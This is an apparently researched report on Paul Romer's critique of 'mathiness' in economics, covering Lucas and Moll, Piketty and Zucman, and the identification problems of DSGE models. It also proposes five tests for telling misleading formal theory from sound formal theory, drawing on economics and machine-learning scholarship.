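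Romer states in his appendix that in the Lucas and Moll model, for any period, however long, and any growth rate above zero, however small, a low enough β keeps growth below that rate for the entire period. He refers readers to his website for the proof. He plotted growth over 500 years for a series of economies with lower and lower β. Growth in year 300 was close to 2 per cent in the economy with the highest β and close to zero in the one with the lowest. The version with the Pareto tail grows at about 2 per cent in the same year. Observers can measure growth only at finite dates, so they could tell that version from an economy with a very low β. Romer added that no set of observations could refute a statement about growth at infinity.

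Information Transfer Economics, a blog that applies ideas from physics to economics, accused Romer of the same fault. The blogger argued that letting β go to zero first describes an economy in which knowledge never arrives, and doubted that anyone lives in one. On the blogger's account, dates are arbitrary labels and the model's only natural unit of time is 1/β, the typical wait for a new idea, so the sensible case is the one where T is much larger than 1/β, as in Lucas and Moll. A commenter suggested that Romer would reply that growth starts from an initial condition, so time since the start does mean something. The blogger answered that nothing marks the start until the first idea arrives.

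The commenter's suggestion seems right for this model, because Lucas and Moll themselves chose a date zero when they put an upper limit on knowledge at that date. They also wrote that β could be "arbitrarily low", so they had the idea of taking it towards zero before Romer did.

Still, their case is much stronger in the real model than with the made-up function. They give an exact solution, which anyone can put numbers into, for the case where everyone meets other people at the same constant rate. Suppose people have 0.04 meetings a year, everyone starts with a productivity of 1, and the share of outside ideas better than any given level z is 1/z². Long-run growth is then 2 per cent. In year 300, growth is already 2 per cent if β is 0.001, and about 1.9 per cent if β is one in a million. It falls to about 1 per cent if β is one in ten million and 0.15 per cent if β is one in a hundred million.

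Growth holds up so well because each new idea spreads exponentially as people copy it. Each tenfold cut in β postpones growth by only about 58 years. The blogger's condition is therefore far stricter than necessary. When β is one in a million, 1/β is a million years, yet growth is near its long-run rate within three centuries. But that economy would hardly be growing in year 100, and anyone keeping records would notice. So Lucas and Moll could have claimed that outside ideas can be extremely rare for each person without much affecting growth after a few centuries. Their actual claim was stronger, and it is false in the ordinary sense of the words.

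Romer's other complaint was about the word "bounded". He points out in *Freshwater Feedback Part 1* that productivity in the alternative version has an upper limit only at date zero. The model treats the population as a continuum, like points on a line, so even at a tiny β some fraction of people have drawn an outside idea by any later date, however early, and those ideas have no upper limit. Readers who disliked the original assumption because it gave some people unlimited productivity at the start face the same problem an instant later.

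Lucas and Moll do not seem to have replied in public. Romer reports that unnamed sympathisers defended them by saying that people in seminar audiences had spotted the property, so any careful reader could work it out, that Lucas and Moll had told no falsehood, and that everybody in economics writes this way. Lucas and Moll did write only that knowledge "at time 0" has a limit. They also disclosed that growth dies out unless either the initial distribution or the outside source has a Pareto tail, from which an attentive reader could tell that the model still needs an inexhaustible supply of ideas, now in a different place. But they offered the second version to reassure people who doubted the first, and those people needed to know how briefly the limit lasts. Romer says that he and others told Lucas and Moll about the problem with the limits before publication, and that they left the analysis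 in.

The paper also uses "rival" in an unusual sense, which Romer did not criticize in his article. Lucas and Moll call knowledge "partially rival" because people need effort and some luck to find someone to learn from. By the usual definition, the effort of acquiring knowledge does not make it rival. In a footnote, they point out that Romer had elsewhere listed costless copying as an attribute of a purely nonrival good, whereas copying in their model takes effort. Joshua Gans quoted this passage in Digitopoly while looking for the politics in the dispute. The word troubled him less than the paper's purpose. Since real economies have imperfect competition, he could not see why anybody needed another demonstration that people would seek knowledge under perfect competition.

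### Piketty and Zucman's wealth ratio

Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman were not defending price-taking, and the complaint against them is about a simple formula. If people save a fixed share s of national income and the economy grows at a rate g, then the ratio of wealth to income eventually settles at

W/Y = s/g

With s at 10 per cent and g at 3 per cent, wealth is about 3.3 times income. If growth halves to 1.5 per cent, the ratio doubles to about 6.7.

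Income and saving in this formula are both net of depreciation, the wear on buildings and machines. Piketty and Zucman noted this and also gave the formula for gross figures, W/Y = s/(g + δ), where δ is the depreciation rate. Romer, following a paper by the economists Per Krusell and Tony Smith, pointed out that people must raise their gross saving to keep net saving fixed as growth slows. Wealth becomes larger relative to income, so replacing what wears out takes up more of what the economy produces. To keep net saving at 10 per cent with depreciation at 3 per cent, people have to raise their gross saving from 18 to 25 per cent.

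The Romer appendix splits the doubling into three factors:

1.33 × 1.38 × 1.09 = 2

The 1.33 is the direct effect of slower growth, which lowers the denominator of the gross formula from (3 + 3) to (1.5 + 3). The 1.38 comes from the rise in gross saving, and the 1.09 from the rise in gross income relative to net income. If people instead kept their gross saving at 18 per cent, the same slowdown would raise the ratio of wealth to net income by about 38 per cent rather than 100.

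The difference is extreme at zero growth. Econbrowser's *Criticisms of Piketty* observes that the net formula then makes the ratio of capital to income infinite. Romer's expression for gross saving shows how that could happen. As growth approaches zero, people would have to save nearly all of their gross income to keep adding to their wealth. In a passage quoted in Econbrowser's *Educating Brad DeLong* (2014), Krusell and Smith say the net formula is "not mathematically incorrect" but depends on the assumption of a constant, positive net saving rate.

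DeLong thought Krusell and Smith were the ones guilty of mathiness. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality*, he objects that they used a depreciation rate of 10 per cent a year, when Piketty's estimates for the whole economy were between 1 and 2 per cent. In France before the First World War, wealth was about seven times annual income, so a 10 per cent rate would mean that depreciation used up 70 per cent of everything the country produced. A later version of their paper used a lower rate, but it was still more than twice Piketty's estimates. Econbrowser had already replied to an earlier round of this criticism that Krusell and Smith's central point contains no particular depreciation rate.

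Both replies are right, but about different things. Whether people hold gross or net saving steady is a question about behaviour, and knowing the depreciation rate doesn't settle it. But the rate determines how much the answer matters. In the example above, with gross saving held at its starting level, halving growth raises the ratio of wealth to net income by about 18 per cent if depreciation is 10 per cent a year, and by about 54 per cent if it is 1.5 per cent. So with depreciation as low as Piketty estimated, more than half of the predicted rise remains even under his critics' assumption about saving.

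This is the weakest of the four charges. Piketty and Zucman defined their terms, warned that the gross formula was different, and used the word "saving" in one consistent sense. Their assumption had a consequence that would have surprised many readers, and they left it out. Romer reports that they disputed his account of what they had done but agreed that doing it would have been wrong.

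## The 2016 critique: unobserved shocks and buried assumptions

Of Romer's 2015 complaints, the closest to his 2016 critique is that Piketty and Zucman left out a large consequence of an assumption. In *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* (2016), he turned from growth theory to the models that economists use to explain recessions and advise central banks. A careful reader could catch most of the faults he alleged in 2015 by comparing a sentence with an equation, but in the 2016 cases the words and equations may agree perfectly. Romer objected that economists put into their models causes that nobody can observe and assumptions that decide the answer but end up looking like findings.

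A rough draft circulated before Romer posted a cleaner version on 14 September 2016. The wording differs, but both versions make the same technical case and compare macroeconomics with string theory.

### How the residual became a cause of recessions

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott launched real business cycle theory in 1982. Its models start from the growth residual, A. If output falls by 3 per cent and measured inputs by 1 per cent, A has fallen by 2 per cent. Solow had left A unexplained, but real business cycle models treat a fall in A as a shock from outside the economy, and a recession as the best response households and firms can make to it. The economist Moses Abramovitz had called the residual "the measure of our ignorance", so Romer renamed it phlogiston, after the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

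Money does nothing in such a model except change prices. Velocity, v, is by definition the value of output divided by the quantity of money:

v = PY/M

Phlogiston has already determined output, Y, so doubling the money supply, M, just doubles the price level, P. According to a report Romer cites, Prescott taught graduate students that postal economics was more central to understanding the economy than monetary economics.

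It is hard to say what a negative shock to technology would be, since firms do not often forget how to make things. One of Romer's correspondents had put the question to Prescott at a student's oral examination. After an awkward silence, Prescott growled, "They're that traffic out there." (The room overlooked a congested bridge.)

The economist David Glasner, in Uneasy Money's *Paul Romer on Modern Macroeconomics, Or, the "All Models Are False" Dodge*, called the method question-begging because economists infer the shocks from the same fluctuations that the shocks are supposed to explain. This is only partly fair, because a modeller can calculate A from output and inputs, feed it into the model, and check what the model predicts about other things. Real business cycle models failed one such test. *On DSGE Models* (Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt, 2018), the main published defence of modern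 macroeconomic models, says they had trouble explaining how much hours of work vary.

The reasoning is circular because it treats a fall in A as a fall in technology. Suppose customers buy less and factories leave a tenth of their machines idle, while the statistics still count every machine. If output varies with the one-third power of capital, it falls by about 3.5 per cent, and all of that appears as a fall in A. Romer noted that the residual is very sensitive to such errors.

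### Trolls, gremlins and caloric

Real business cycle models were the first dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. In a DSGE model, households and firms plan ahead, random shocks disturb their plans, and all markets adjust together. In later versions, called New Keynesian models, prices and wages change slowly, so a central bank can affect output. These versions also added more shocks, and Romer gave those names too.

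| Romer's name | What the shock changes | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Phlogiston | The consumption goods that given inputs produce | Technology shock |
| Investment-specific phlogiston | The capital goods that given inputs produce | Investment-specific technology shock |
| Troll | Everybody's wages | Wage mark-up shock |
| Gremlin | The price of output | Price mark-up shock |
| Aether | Investors' willingness to take risks | Risk premium shock |
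| Caloric | How much leisure people want | Labour supply shock |

Modellers include so many shocks for a technical reason. If a single shock drove both output and inflation, the model would imply an exact relationship between the two, which real data would never satisfy, and the standard method of estimation would fail. Chatelain and Ralf (2018) observe in *Publish and Perish* that modellers therefore add as many shocks as they have data series. Some of these shocks are really error terms, which absorb whatever the rest of the model gets wrong. Every statistical model has error terms, and they become a problem only when someone reports them as the cause of inflation.

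Romer's main example does report them that way. In 2007, Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters fitted a DSGE model to seven American data series: output, consumption, investment, wages, hours worked, inflation and the interest rate. They concluded that inflation was driven mostly by price mark-up shocks in the short run and wage mark-up shocks in the long run, with monetary policy shocks accounting for only a small fraction. When other economists objected that the mark-up shocks were implausibly large, Smets and Wouters cited work that shrank them substantially by adding shocks to people's taste for leisure. Some of the effects attributed to wage and price mark-up shocks, which Romer calls the troll and the gremlin, could therefore equally be attributed to shocks to taste for leisure, which he calls caloric.

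### The Volcker disinflation

Romer proposed a factual test for any theory in which monetary policy hardly matters. Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in August 1979 and soon announced a change in how it operated. The real federal funds rate, which is the interest rate banks pay to borrow reserves from each other, adjusted for inflation, rose from roughly zero to about 5 per cent. Two recessions followed. Output fell by 2.2 per cent in the first, and unemployment rose from 6.3 to 7.8 per cent. Output fell by 2.9 per cent in the second, and unemployment rose from 7.2 to 10.8 per cent. Inflation fell abruptly. Federal Reserve officials had expected the change to raise the funds rate promptly and dampen inflation. Romer thought that anyone who still doubted the power of monetary policy would have to attribute the rise in the rate to an imaginary shock.

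Arnold Kling, one of the doubters, concedes in *Paul Romer, Macroeconomics, and Trouble* that this episode is the hardest one for his side. He objects that part of the rise in the real rate came from falling inflation, that long-term interest rates also rose dramatically, and that nobody can show that changes in the money supply are a cause and not a response. The first objection is weak, because a central bank that keeps its rate high while inflation falls is still choosing a tight policy. Naked Keynesianism's *Count to 10* (2016) adds that commodity prices fell and that workers lost bargaining power. These points reduce the share of the disinflation that can be credited to the Federal Reserve, but not to zero.

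The episode is good evidence against real business cycle theory, but less clearly evidence against Smets and Wouters. In models like theirs, a central bank normally follows a rule for responding to inflation and output, and a monetary policy shock is a departure from that rule. The central bank could have a large effect through the rule even if departures from it explain little. Monetary policy shocks can also have a small average effect over several decades even if their effect in one episode was large.

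Christiano and colleagues agree with Romer about the older theory. They say economists lost interest in it partly because it failed to help explain the severe recession of the Volcker years. In their own estimates, an unexpected cut in interest rates gradually raises output, consumption and investment, and the effect then wears off. They repeated the estimation 700 times with different starting dates and numbers of time lags, and the basic pattern held up well.

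All 700 estimates depend on the assumption that a monetary policy shock has no immediate effect on output or inflation. Romer calls such an input a "fact with unknown truth value" because the estimates rely on it being true but cannot be used to test it. Christiano and colleagues state the assumption openly and cite studies that avoid it by measuring how markets move just before and after a central bank's announcement. The results of those studies broadly agree with their own.

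### One scatter of points, two answers

Romer used an artificial labour market to explain why economists need such inputs. He drew a supply curve and a demand curve, both straight lines in logarithms, let them shift at random, and recorded the wage and the hours worked each time. He then tried to estimate the elasticity of labour demand, the percentage by which employers cut hours when the wage rises by 1 per cent. Each observation showed only where the two curves crossed. When he used a statistics program to estimate both slopes and both intercepts, it returned an error.

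Romer next ran the program with the restriction that the supply curve is vertical, meaning that people work the same hours at any wage, and got an answer. He then replaced this restriction with another, that the supply curve passes through the origin, and got a different answer. At least one of the restrictions must be false, but the data points cannot show which.

Some made-up numbers show how far apart the answers can be. With w for the log of the wage and ℓ for the log of hours, the curves are:

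Demand: ℓ = a − bw + random shift

Supply: ℓ = c + dw + random shift

Suppose w and ℓ both average 3, have equal variances, and have a correlation of −0.5. If the two shifts are independent of each other, the slopes must satisfy

b = (1 + 0.5d) / (0.5 + d)

and every pair of slopes that does so fits the data equally well. A vertical supply curve means d = 0, so the demand elasticity b is 2. A supply curve through the origin means c = 0 and d = 1, so b is 1. A rise in the wage therefore costs workers twice as many hours under the first assumption as under the second. The second assumption even depends on the units. If the economist records the wage in cents instead of dollars, a supply curve through the origin gives a demand elasticity of about 1.34.

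Even the independence of the shifts is an assumption, and Romer admitted to having slipped it into his own example.

Romer prefers to use natural experiments. An economist would look for two neighbouring periods that were alike except for something that shifted the supply of labour, and ignore the rest of the data. The estimate would be less precise, but other people could check the history behind it. Romer had once relied on Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's account of the late-1930s recession. After later researchers questioned how clean an experiment that was, he put more weight on the Volcker years. Christiano and colleagues reply that no two episodes are exactly alike, so economists still need a model to apply the lessons of one to another.

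### Counting what the data leave open

The problem grows with the number of variables. If each of m variables can depend on all the others, there are m(m − 1) slopes and m constants, or m² parameters. Romer allows the random shifts to be correlated in any way, so the variances and correlations in the data can't help determine these parameters. Only the m averages can, and they give m equations. With two variables, as in the labour market, there are four parameters and two equations. With seven, as in the Smets-Wouters model, there are 49 parameters and 7 equations, so the economist has to supply 42 parameters from somewhere else.

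Expectations make this worse. Letting each variable also depend on what people expect all seven to be adds 49 parameters but no equations, leaving 91 parameters to supply. Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent suggested in 1979 that rational expectations would help, because the theory links the equations. But economists often cannot tell from data whether people have rational expectations. Chatelain and Ralf point to work in which New Keynesian models with rational expectations make exactly the same predictions as older models where people extrapolate from the past.

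In his draft, Romer is too quick to apply the count of 42 directly to the Smets-Wouters model. His calculation leaves out any effect of one quarter on the next, and DSGE models rely heavily on those effects. Komunjer and Ng (2011), in *Dynamic Identification of Dynamic Stochastic General Equilibrium Models*, use variances and correlations as well as averages to analyze identification, and say that the classical results for simultaneous equations do not carry over. The Smets-Wouters model also doesn't have 49 free slopes. McDonald and Shalizi (2022), in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, count 59 parameters, of which the economist estimates 36, derives 18 from the others and fixes 5 in advance. Theory supplies most of the missing restrictions, but Romer's objection still applies to them because they are also facts that somebody has fed in.

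### How a prior fixes a different parameter

Smets and Wouters used Bayesian estimation. The economist gives each parameter a prior, a probability distribution that represents what is known before seeing the data. Software then combines the priors with the data to produce a posterior distribution. Romer looked for the identifying assumptions and found a clue in the software's user guide, which listed help with identifying parameters among the advantages of priors. He concluded that being a Bayesian means "your software never barfs" (quoted by Niepelt in *The Trouble with Macroeconomics*).

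In a model of the labour market, the prior on one parameter can determine the estimate of another. Suppose an economist gives the intercept of the supply curve a tight prior, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and gives the demand elasticity a very loose one. However much data the economist collects, the posterior for the elasticity will lie mostly between 0.99 and 1.01. If the economist centres the same tight prior on 3 instead, which makes the supply curve roughly vertical, the posterior for the elasticity will lie mostly between 1.9 and 2.1.

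In both cases, the published table would show a loose prior and a tight posterior for the elasticity, and most readers would conclude that the data had been informative. The data did contribute the equation linking the two slopes, but the prior on the intercept determined which pair of slopes satisfying it became the estimate, and few readers would think to check that prior. An economist who disliked the first elasticity could adjust the prior on the intercept until the model produced a preferred one.

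Christiano and colleagues recommend comparing each prior with its posterior, which helps readers see what the data added but would not catch this problem. *On Identification of Bayesian DSGE Models* proves that a parameter's posterior can differ from its prior even when the data cannot identify the parameter and the priors are independent. The paper proposes two other indicators that avoid this difficulty.

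### How a derivation hides an assumption

An economist who simply announced that the supply curve passes through the origin would face questions. Romer showed how to reach the same place by algebra. Assume a representative person who enjoys consumption and dislikes work, with a disutility of γL^α/α for working L hours. Here α is greater than 1, and γ is a random variable that tracks the level of aether. (Romer had run out of names, and aether here affects the taste for work.) The person works until another hour's disutility equals the wage:

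W = γL^(α−1)

Taking logarithms gives the supply curve:

ℓ = w/(α − 1) − log γ/(α − 1)

Finally, assume that log γ is normally distributed with mean zero. The last term then averages zero, and the supply curve has no intercept. If the mean were μ instead, the intercept would be −μ/(α − 1), and the estimated elasticity of demand would change with it.

So the whole result depends on the zero in a routine statement about the distribution of an error term. Romer chose the example because hardly anyone reads those statements. A critic who noticed the assumption could not prove it wrong, since nobody can measure the average level of aether. Deriving the supply curve from preferences and optimisation makes it look better founded, but a bare assumption still identifies the model. Romer credited the Keynesian modellers of the 1970s with at least making their assumptions openly.

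### What happens when people test the model

Romer said that Smets and Wouters's 2007 paper never uses the words "identify" or "identification". He cited several studies to show that specialists already knew about the problem. Nikolay Iskrev, and separately Komunjer and Ng, had found that the model is not identified without information from the priors. Alexei Onatski and Noah Williams had put different priors into an earlier version and got different estimates of its structure.

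McDonald and Shalizi later tested the model in two ways. They first simulated data from the model using known parameters, then tried to recover those parameters from the data. Even with 275 years of quarterly data and a search that started from the true values, some of the estimates were wrong. The estimated response of labour supply to wages was about 93 per cent too low. This is a practical failure, and it doesn't show whether unlimited data could identify the model in principle.

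They then gave the model the real data with the labels swapped, so that it might receive hours worked as inflation and investment as hours worked. They tried all 5,039 wrong orders. Depending on how they measured the errors, between 38 and 51 per cent of these produced better average forecasts than the right order. This counts against a model meant to describe the structure of the economy, but the forecasts covered roughly 2006 to 2018, a period dominated by a financial crisis that the model was not built to handle. On the data used to fit the model, with the priors taken into account, the right order beat every wrong one.

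The published estimates are also not just a product of one method. *Fitting Dynamically Misspecified Models* (2024) re-estimated the model with a technique that allows for the model being wrong and got similar values, though the margins of error were almost always larger.

### The defences

Friedman argued in 1953 that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". Romer complained that macroeconomists used this line, or the newer "all models are false", to dismiss any inconvenient fact. Glasner thought Friedman would have been right if he had written "simple" instead of "unrealistic". He traced the newer slogan to the statistician George Box, who actually wrote "wrong" rather than "false". Box added that scientists must therefore watch for what is "importantly wrong". He also regarded too many parameters as a mark of mediocrity, so citing him is a poor way to defend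 a model with 59 of them.

Friedman's position does offer a real defence, because he wanted economists to judge theories by their predictions, but DSGE models have a mixed forecasting record. McDonald and Shalizi take it as established that the models forecast badly. Christiano and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which the New York Federal Reserve's model, which includes a financial sector, forecast growth and inflation about as well as private forecasters. The model also predicted the slow recovery after the financial crisis better than the Federal Reserve's own policy committee.

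The stronger defence is that the assumptions can come from evidence about individual firms and households. Christiano and colleagues, who make this case, concede much of Romer's premise. They accept that macroeconomic data cannot distinguish between many DSGE models that give different policy advice, and are often uninformative about particular parameters. But if a model fits those data only when firms change their prices every two years, and surveys of prices show much more frequent changes, a prior can rule that version out. Anyone can check a prior of this kind, so it is no longer a fact with unknown truth value.

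This answers Romer for some parameters but not for others. Smets and Wouters's prior for price-setting centres on an even chance that a firm keeps its price unchanged in any quarter. That implies a price change about every two quarters, which economists can compare with actual prices. But Smets and Wouters also needed a prior for how long a price mark-up shock lasts, which no survey of firms can measure.

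Narayana Kocherlakota, a former president of the Minneapolis Federal Reserve, also doubted that richer data would be enough. In *Thoughts on "The Trouble with Macroeconomics"* (2016), he largely accepted Romer's criticism of method, though not his account of the profession. He pointed out that the models' assumptions about expectations and competition came mostly from theoretical introspection decades earlier, and that they affect the answers to basic questions about monetary policy. Modellers who add many kinds of household must still decide how those households differ and how they form expectations. He feared that academic incentives would lead many modellers to make those choices without evidence.

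Christiano and colleagues also consider DSGE models more transparent than the alternative, in which economists weigh competing forces in their heads. An early draft of their paper called people who do this "dilettantes", and Noah Smith replied on Noahpinion that the best recent critic of DSGE models, Anton Korinek, builds them for a living. Christiano and colleagues have a point about transparency, since published models list their assumptions and informal judgements usually don't. But Romer asked which assumptions produced the result, and a reader with the complete list may still be unable to tell. Modellers could help by changing the doubtful priors one at a time and publishing how far the main conclusions move.

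## Tests for telling mathiness from sound formal theory

In his 2015 article, Romer says that readers who still trust mathematical theory check that a theoretical paper's formal arguments are correct, that its words fit its symbols tightly, and that its concepts "have implications for measurement and observation". His complaint about Lucas and Moll suggests also checking whether readers learn of any property of the model that would change their minds. His 2016 critique suggests checking whether an assumption has come to look like a finding.

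Writers on machine learning, finance and environmental policy have proposed criteria that overlap with Romer's. None of them offers a combined list. The grouping into five tests is this report's own, but each test draws on published criteria.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Words match symbols | Each key word keeps one meaning, and the symbol with that name behaves accordingly | The argument relies on a meaning that the equations do not give the word |
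| Variables have measurable referents | For each variable in a claim about the world, the author gives a unit and a way to measure it | The author makes the claim without saying what anyone would measure |
| Decisive properties are disclosed | The author states, beside the conclusion, which features of the model it depends on | Readers must dig out of the algebra something that would change their view of the conclusion |
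| Conclusions follow | The mathematics establishes the stated conclusion, with its conditions attached | The stated conclusion is stronger than the proven one, or about something else |
| Identifying assumptions are visible | The author separates what the data settled from what the author supplied, and shows how far the result depends on the supplied part | An input looks like an estimate |

### Claims that go beyond the mathematics

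In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) applied Romer's term to their own field. They use "mathiness" to mean mixing formal and informal claims in a way that lets vague definitions hide problems in the theory and an appearance of technical depth make weak arguments in the prose seem stronger. Zachary Lipton recalled that early in his doctorate, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations. The colleague didn't approve of the practice but thought it would make the paper more convincing to reviewers.

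Lipton and Steinhardt's best example is Adam, a method for training neural networks. The paper that introduced it reported strong results in practice and included a theorem that the method converges on convex problems, where any local minimum is also a global minimum. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem gave no guarantee for the method's main use. The proof later turned out to be wrong, but a correct proof would have been just as irrelevant to that use. Lipton and Steinhardt call this a spurious theorem, and Steinhardt admits to a similar digression in one of his own papers.

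Other claims are hard to check because readers can't tell whether they are formal. One paper argued that neural networks are difficult to train because of saddle points, where the error is lowest in some directions and highest in others, rather than local minima, where the error is lower than at all nearby points. Its evidence included a result from physics that in high dimensions all local minima probably have an error close to the lowest possible. That could mean that the gap vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, or only that it is small in typical cases. Lipton and Steinhardt understood it partly as a claim about typical cases, but they could not be sure without a stated theorem.

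Lipton and Steinhardt treat misleading language as a separate fault, though much of it fails the test of whether the words match the symbols. In machine learning, "generalization" means how well a system does on new examples from the same source as its training data. Readers easily take it to mean how well the system does in the real world, and so overestimate the system. Lipton and Steinhardt also object to an equation in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that relates intelligence to "optimization power" as though each were a single quantity.

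After a paper is published, people can also claim more than its mathematics supports. In *Chameleons* (Pfleiderer 2020), the finance economist Paul Pfleiderer uses "bookshelf model" as a neutral term for an argument that certain results follow from certain assumptions. Such a model may be a toy. People turn it into a chameleon when they use its conclusions to explain the economy or recommend a policy, then answer criticism of its assumptions by saying that all models are unrealistic. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes Pfleiderer's account of how this begins. "Q shows that X" should be shorthand for "X follows from Q's assumptions", but some people start treating X as a plausible statement about the world.

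Pfleiderer's first example is *Why High Leverage is Optimal for Banks* (DeAngelo and Stulz 2013). A bank has high leverage if it funds itself mostly with deposits and other debt rather than its owners' money. In the model, people pay a premium for deposits they can turn into cash at any time, so banks do best by issuing as many as they can. The model leaves out taxes, deposit insurance and conflicts of interest inside the bank, and the main results assume that the bank's assets carry no risk. In *Camaleones* (Pfleiderer 2014), the Spanish translation of his essay, Pfleiderer answers with an imaginary paper by Bacardi and Mondavi that leaves out liver disease and drunk driving, and proves that people should drink alcohol all their waking hours.

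Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz list most of their omissions in the second sentence of their abstract, so they do fairly well on disclosure. But the title states no conditions, and they then say in the abstract that the model can explain why leverage limits make it harder for regulated banks to compete with unregulated ones. *The Economist* then cited the paper in a 2013 article arguing that forcing banks to hold more capital is not always wise.

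### Hunting for assumptions

A modeller who varies one assumption at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. Suppose a forecast depends on x times y, and both start at 0. Changing either one to 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, but changing both raises the product to 1. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum*, compare the usual practice of varying one assumption at a time to testing a scaffold of several ladders by shaking one ladder at a time.

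They propose a wider check, called sensitivity auditing, for models that inform public policy. Ordinary sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes with its inputs. An audit also covers where the inputs came from and whether the model addresses the right question. The first of its seven rules is to check for rhetorical use of a model, meaning use that serves to confuse people, as elites and clergy once used Latin. Under the other six, the auditor should hunt for assumptions, watch for modellers who understate the uncertainty of their inputs, find the sensitive assumptions before a critic does, aim for transparency, "do the right sums", and explore all the assumptions together.

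One of their examples concerns overhead power lines. The Dutch government asked its public health institute how many cases of childhood leukaemia the lines would cause if an observed association were causal. The institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, in a national total of 110. Other researchers later found 35 assumptions behind the figure, some of which the institute had not stated, and asked a group of experts to rank them by their likely influence on the result. The experts ranked the assumption that power lines cause leukaemia at all highest. The most influential assumptions also had the weakest support. The most troublesome ones were already built into the risk figures that the institute's model took from other disciplines.

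### Three economic cases

The tests give different results for Solow's capital, McGrattan and Prescott's "location", and the technology shock in real business cycle theory.

| Test | Solow's capital | "Location" | Technology shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words match symbols | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Variables have measurable referents | Pass | Fail | Partly |
| Decisive properties are disclosed | Pass | Partly | Pass |
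| Conclusions follow | Pass | Pass | Pass, within the model |
| Identifying assumptions are visible | Does not apply | Partly | Fail |

Solow's 1956 paper is theoretical, so it has no estimates that could depend on a hidden assumption. It comes closest to failing on measurement, because economists fought for so long over how to measure capital. Information Transfer Economics' *Mathiness and Solow production function* (2015) goes much further, presenting the model's usual production function, Y = AK^α L^(1−α), as the best place to see mathiness. That worry seems fair for the residual, A, but not for K. Romer did not think Solow had to explain A as well, because a good model concentrates on some questions and leaves others for later.

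The term "location" fails the wording test because its meaning in the equations matches neither of its existing meanings. It also fails the measurement test because nobody has shown that population measures it. McGrattan and Prescott partly pass the disclosure test because they state the link to population, but they don't say how much of their result comes from it.

The technology shock is measured by movements in A, but idle machines also lower A, and the word "technology" doesn't cover them. Real business cycle theorists openly rely on movements in A. They also claim that those movements are changes in technology, and the label "technology shock" makes that claim look like a measurement.

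Someone who checked only the algebra would have found nothing wrong with either of the weaker cases. Adding up the scores doesn't make sense, because one failure is enough to undermine the argument if the conclusion depends on it.

### Toy models, pure theory and new concepts

The test on measurement applies only to claims about the world. Many models come with no such claim, so applying the test to every model would rule out a good deal of respectable theory. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2022), in *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations*, compare an economic theory to an architect's scale model of a town square. The architect may be showing a square that exists, proposing a new one, or finding out whether certain buildings would fit in the space. Economists sometimes call a model with the last purpose analytical. Gilboa and colleagues also discuss Kenneth Arrow's impossibility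 theorem, which shows that any method of combining people's preferences that meets certain conditions must make one person a dictator. They read it as a result about what social scientists can design, and on that reading nobody has to measure anything to use it.

Work like this passes the tests as long as its authors keep to the purpose they announced. Gilboa and colleagues report that the purpose changes easily. An economist may suggest a model as a description of reality and then, in front of an aggressive audience, present it as "merely an exercise". They consider this normal for theories with several uses, but it is very close to what Pfleiderer complains about.

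They also retell a famous case in which the change did no harm. According to legend, the economist Maurice Allais caught the statistician Leonard Savage in 1952 making choices that broke Savage's own axioms of rational choice. Savage came back the next day and said that the axioms could help him correct such choices. He was now recommending the axioms and no longer claimed that they described his own choices. The change becomes objectionable when an economist makes it to answer critics and later goes back to using the axioms as a description.

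In *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling* (2023), the economic theorist Robert Sugden accepts some of the defences that Gilboa and colleagues report, but argues that economists use others to support modelling of little or no scientific value. The five tests cannot settle that argument, because they detect misleading theory, and a model can be useless without misleading anyone. Sugden had already suggested a standard for usefulness in *Credible Worlds* (2000), where he wrote that people can infer more from a model when it is more credible as an account of "what could have been true".

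Toy models are harder to judge once somebody applies them. The economist Dani Rodrik's rule, which Conversable Economist reproduces, is that a model can have unrealistic assumptions as long as they are not critical. An assumption is critical if making it more realistic would change the conclusion. In Prospect's *Dani Rodrik when economics works and when it doesn't*, he adds that a model captures only one of many causal effects, so it is most useful where that effect dominates. In *Rights and wrongs of economic modelling*, the philosopher Mäki (2018) wondered whether Rodrik's book would one day stand beside Milton Friedman's 1953 essay. Friedman wanted economists to judge a model by its predictions alone, whereas Rodrik's rule lets a critic challenge any assumption that decides the result. The disclosure test depends on Rodrik being right about this.

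Pfleiderer thinks economists should discard models with implausible critical assumptions before anyone tests them formally. Hatcher and Minford (2023) object in *Chameleon models in economics* that economists should test such models rigorously against data wherever possible. That is good advice when a decisive test exists, but often there isn't one. For example, some economists believe that short-term debt disciplines bank managers, because a manager who tried to extract money from the bank would set off a run. Pfleiderer asked people who called this an empirical question what evidence would settle it, and most of them rolled their eyes.

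He thought known facts already counted against the idea. JP Morgan lost $6.2 billion on bad trades in 2012 without suffering a run, so fear of a run would hardly have stopped its chief executive from demanding a bonus of that size. Creditors may have stayed calm because they expected the government to rescue the bank, but that expectation would have made the threat even weaker. Checking an idea against known facts takes little effort, and it may be the main test available for forecasts of things that have never happened.

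Theorists should get some time to work out how to measure a new concept. Romer recalled that Becker's promotion of the phrase "human capital" deeply offended many people, including economists. The phrase succeeded within economics partly because the theory had immediate implications for measurement. Solow's model likewise led Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches to work at length on measuring capital, and national statistics now reflect that work. An author should therefore pass this test by proposing a believable way to measure a new concept, even if nobody has carried it out. But proposals are easy to make, so an author who is still drawing conclusions from an unmeasured variable years later should no longer pass.

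### Why motive is left out

Vollrath argued that Romer's motives for making the charge were irrelevant to it, and Romer agreed. The same reasoning applies to the people he accused, because whether a sentence matches an equation doesn't depend on its author's motives. Romer had trouble sticking to this, as his later rule about intent shows.

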